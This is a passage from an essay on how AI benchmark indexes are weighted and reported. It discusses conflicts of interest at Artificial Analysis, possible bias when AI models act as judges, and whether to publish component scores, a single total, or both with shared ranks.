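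Finally, readers should ask who gains from the ranking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a standard is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from the verdict, though this alone doesn't make it false. The paper proposes recording who wrote the standard, who may revise it, who has a material interest in it, who certifies results, and whether outsiders can verify them.

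Artificial Analysis doesn't develop the models at the top of its index, so it has less of a conflict of interest than a company ranking its own product. But it is not entirely independent of those models' developers, and it disclosed that it had supported Anthropic with an evaluation of Fable 5.1 before release. AA-Briefcase uses AI models to judge other models' work, and these judges may favour models from their own family. To reduce any such bias, Artificial Analysis now draws the judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

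### Profiles without a total

An author who expects the weights to be disputed could publish only the component scores. The UN expert group on alternatives to GDP did this, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues say that leaving out a total was "not a shortcoming". Separate scores don't commit readers to weights they would reject, and they let a buyer who needs reliable citations see immediately if a model lacks them.

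The main objection is that readers will form an unstated average anyway. Someone looking at the table for Fable and Astra might count wins and conclude that Astra is ahead by four to three. That count is also an index. It weights the seven components equally and ignores the size of each gap, so a tiny lead counts as much as a lead of 21.6 points. Another reader might remember only the first row. Dawes found that people tend to combine information less well than a simple formula does.

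Without a total, companies can also more easily quote only their best results. OpenAI could advertise Astra's four leads and Anthropic could advertise Fable's three, and both claims would be true. A total with weights fixed in advance makes this harder, though a company can still quote whichever index favours it.

Readers who make their own averages can at least fit them to their needs. A law firm that writes down how much it cares about citations, long documents and cost will probably choose better than one that relies on a general index. The case for publishing only a profile is therefore strongest when readers have a specific use in mind and time to work out their weights, or when one low score would rule a system out. It is weak for newspaper readers and people following progress over many years, who will want one number and will take it from somewhere else if the author doesn't supply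 it.

Publishing both the total and the category scores serves more readers. Raschka's catalogue shows the official total beside scores for the four categories. He warns against recalculating the total from those scores, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index, while the rating on the model's page can change. An author can prevent this confusion by publishing the exact scores used to calculate the total.

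An author can also print the range of totals under the listed weightings beside the main figure, and give systems a shared rank when a defensible weighting would reverse their order. Under this rule, Fable 5.1 and Astra would share first place even if one had scored 53.4 and the other 52.6. An online tool like the Better Life Index would let readers enter their own weights, and if it displayed those weights next to the result, readers' averages would be explicit.
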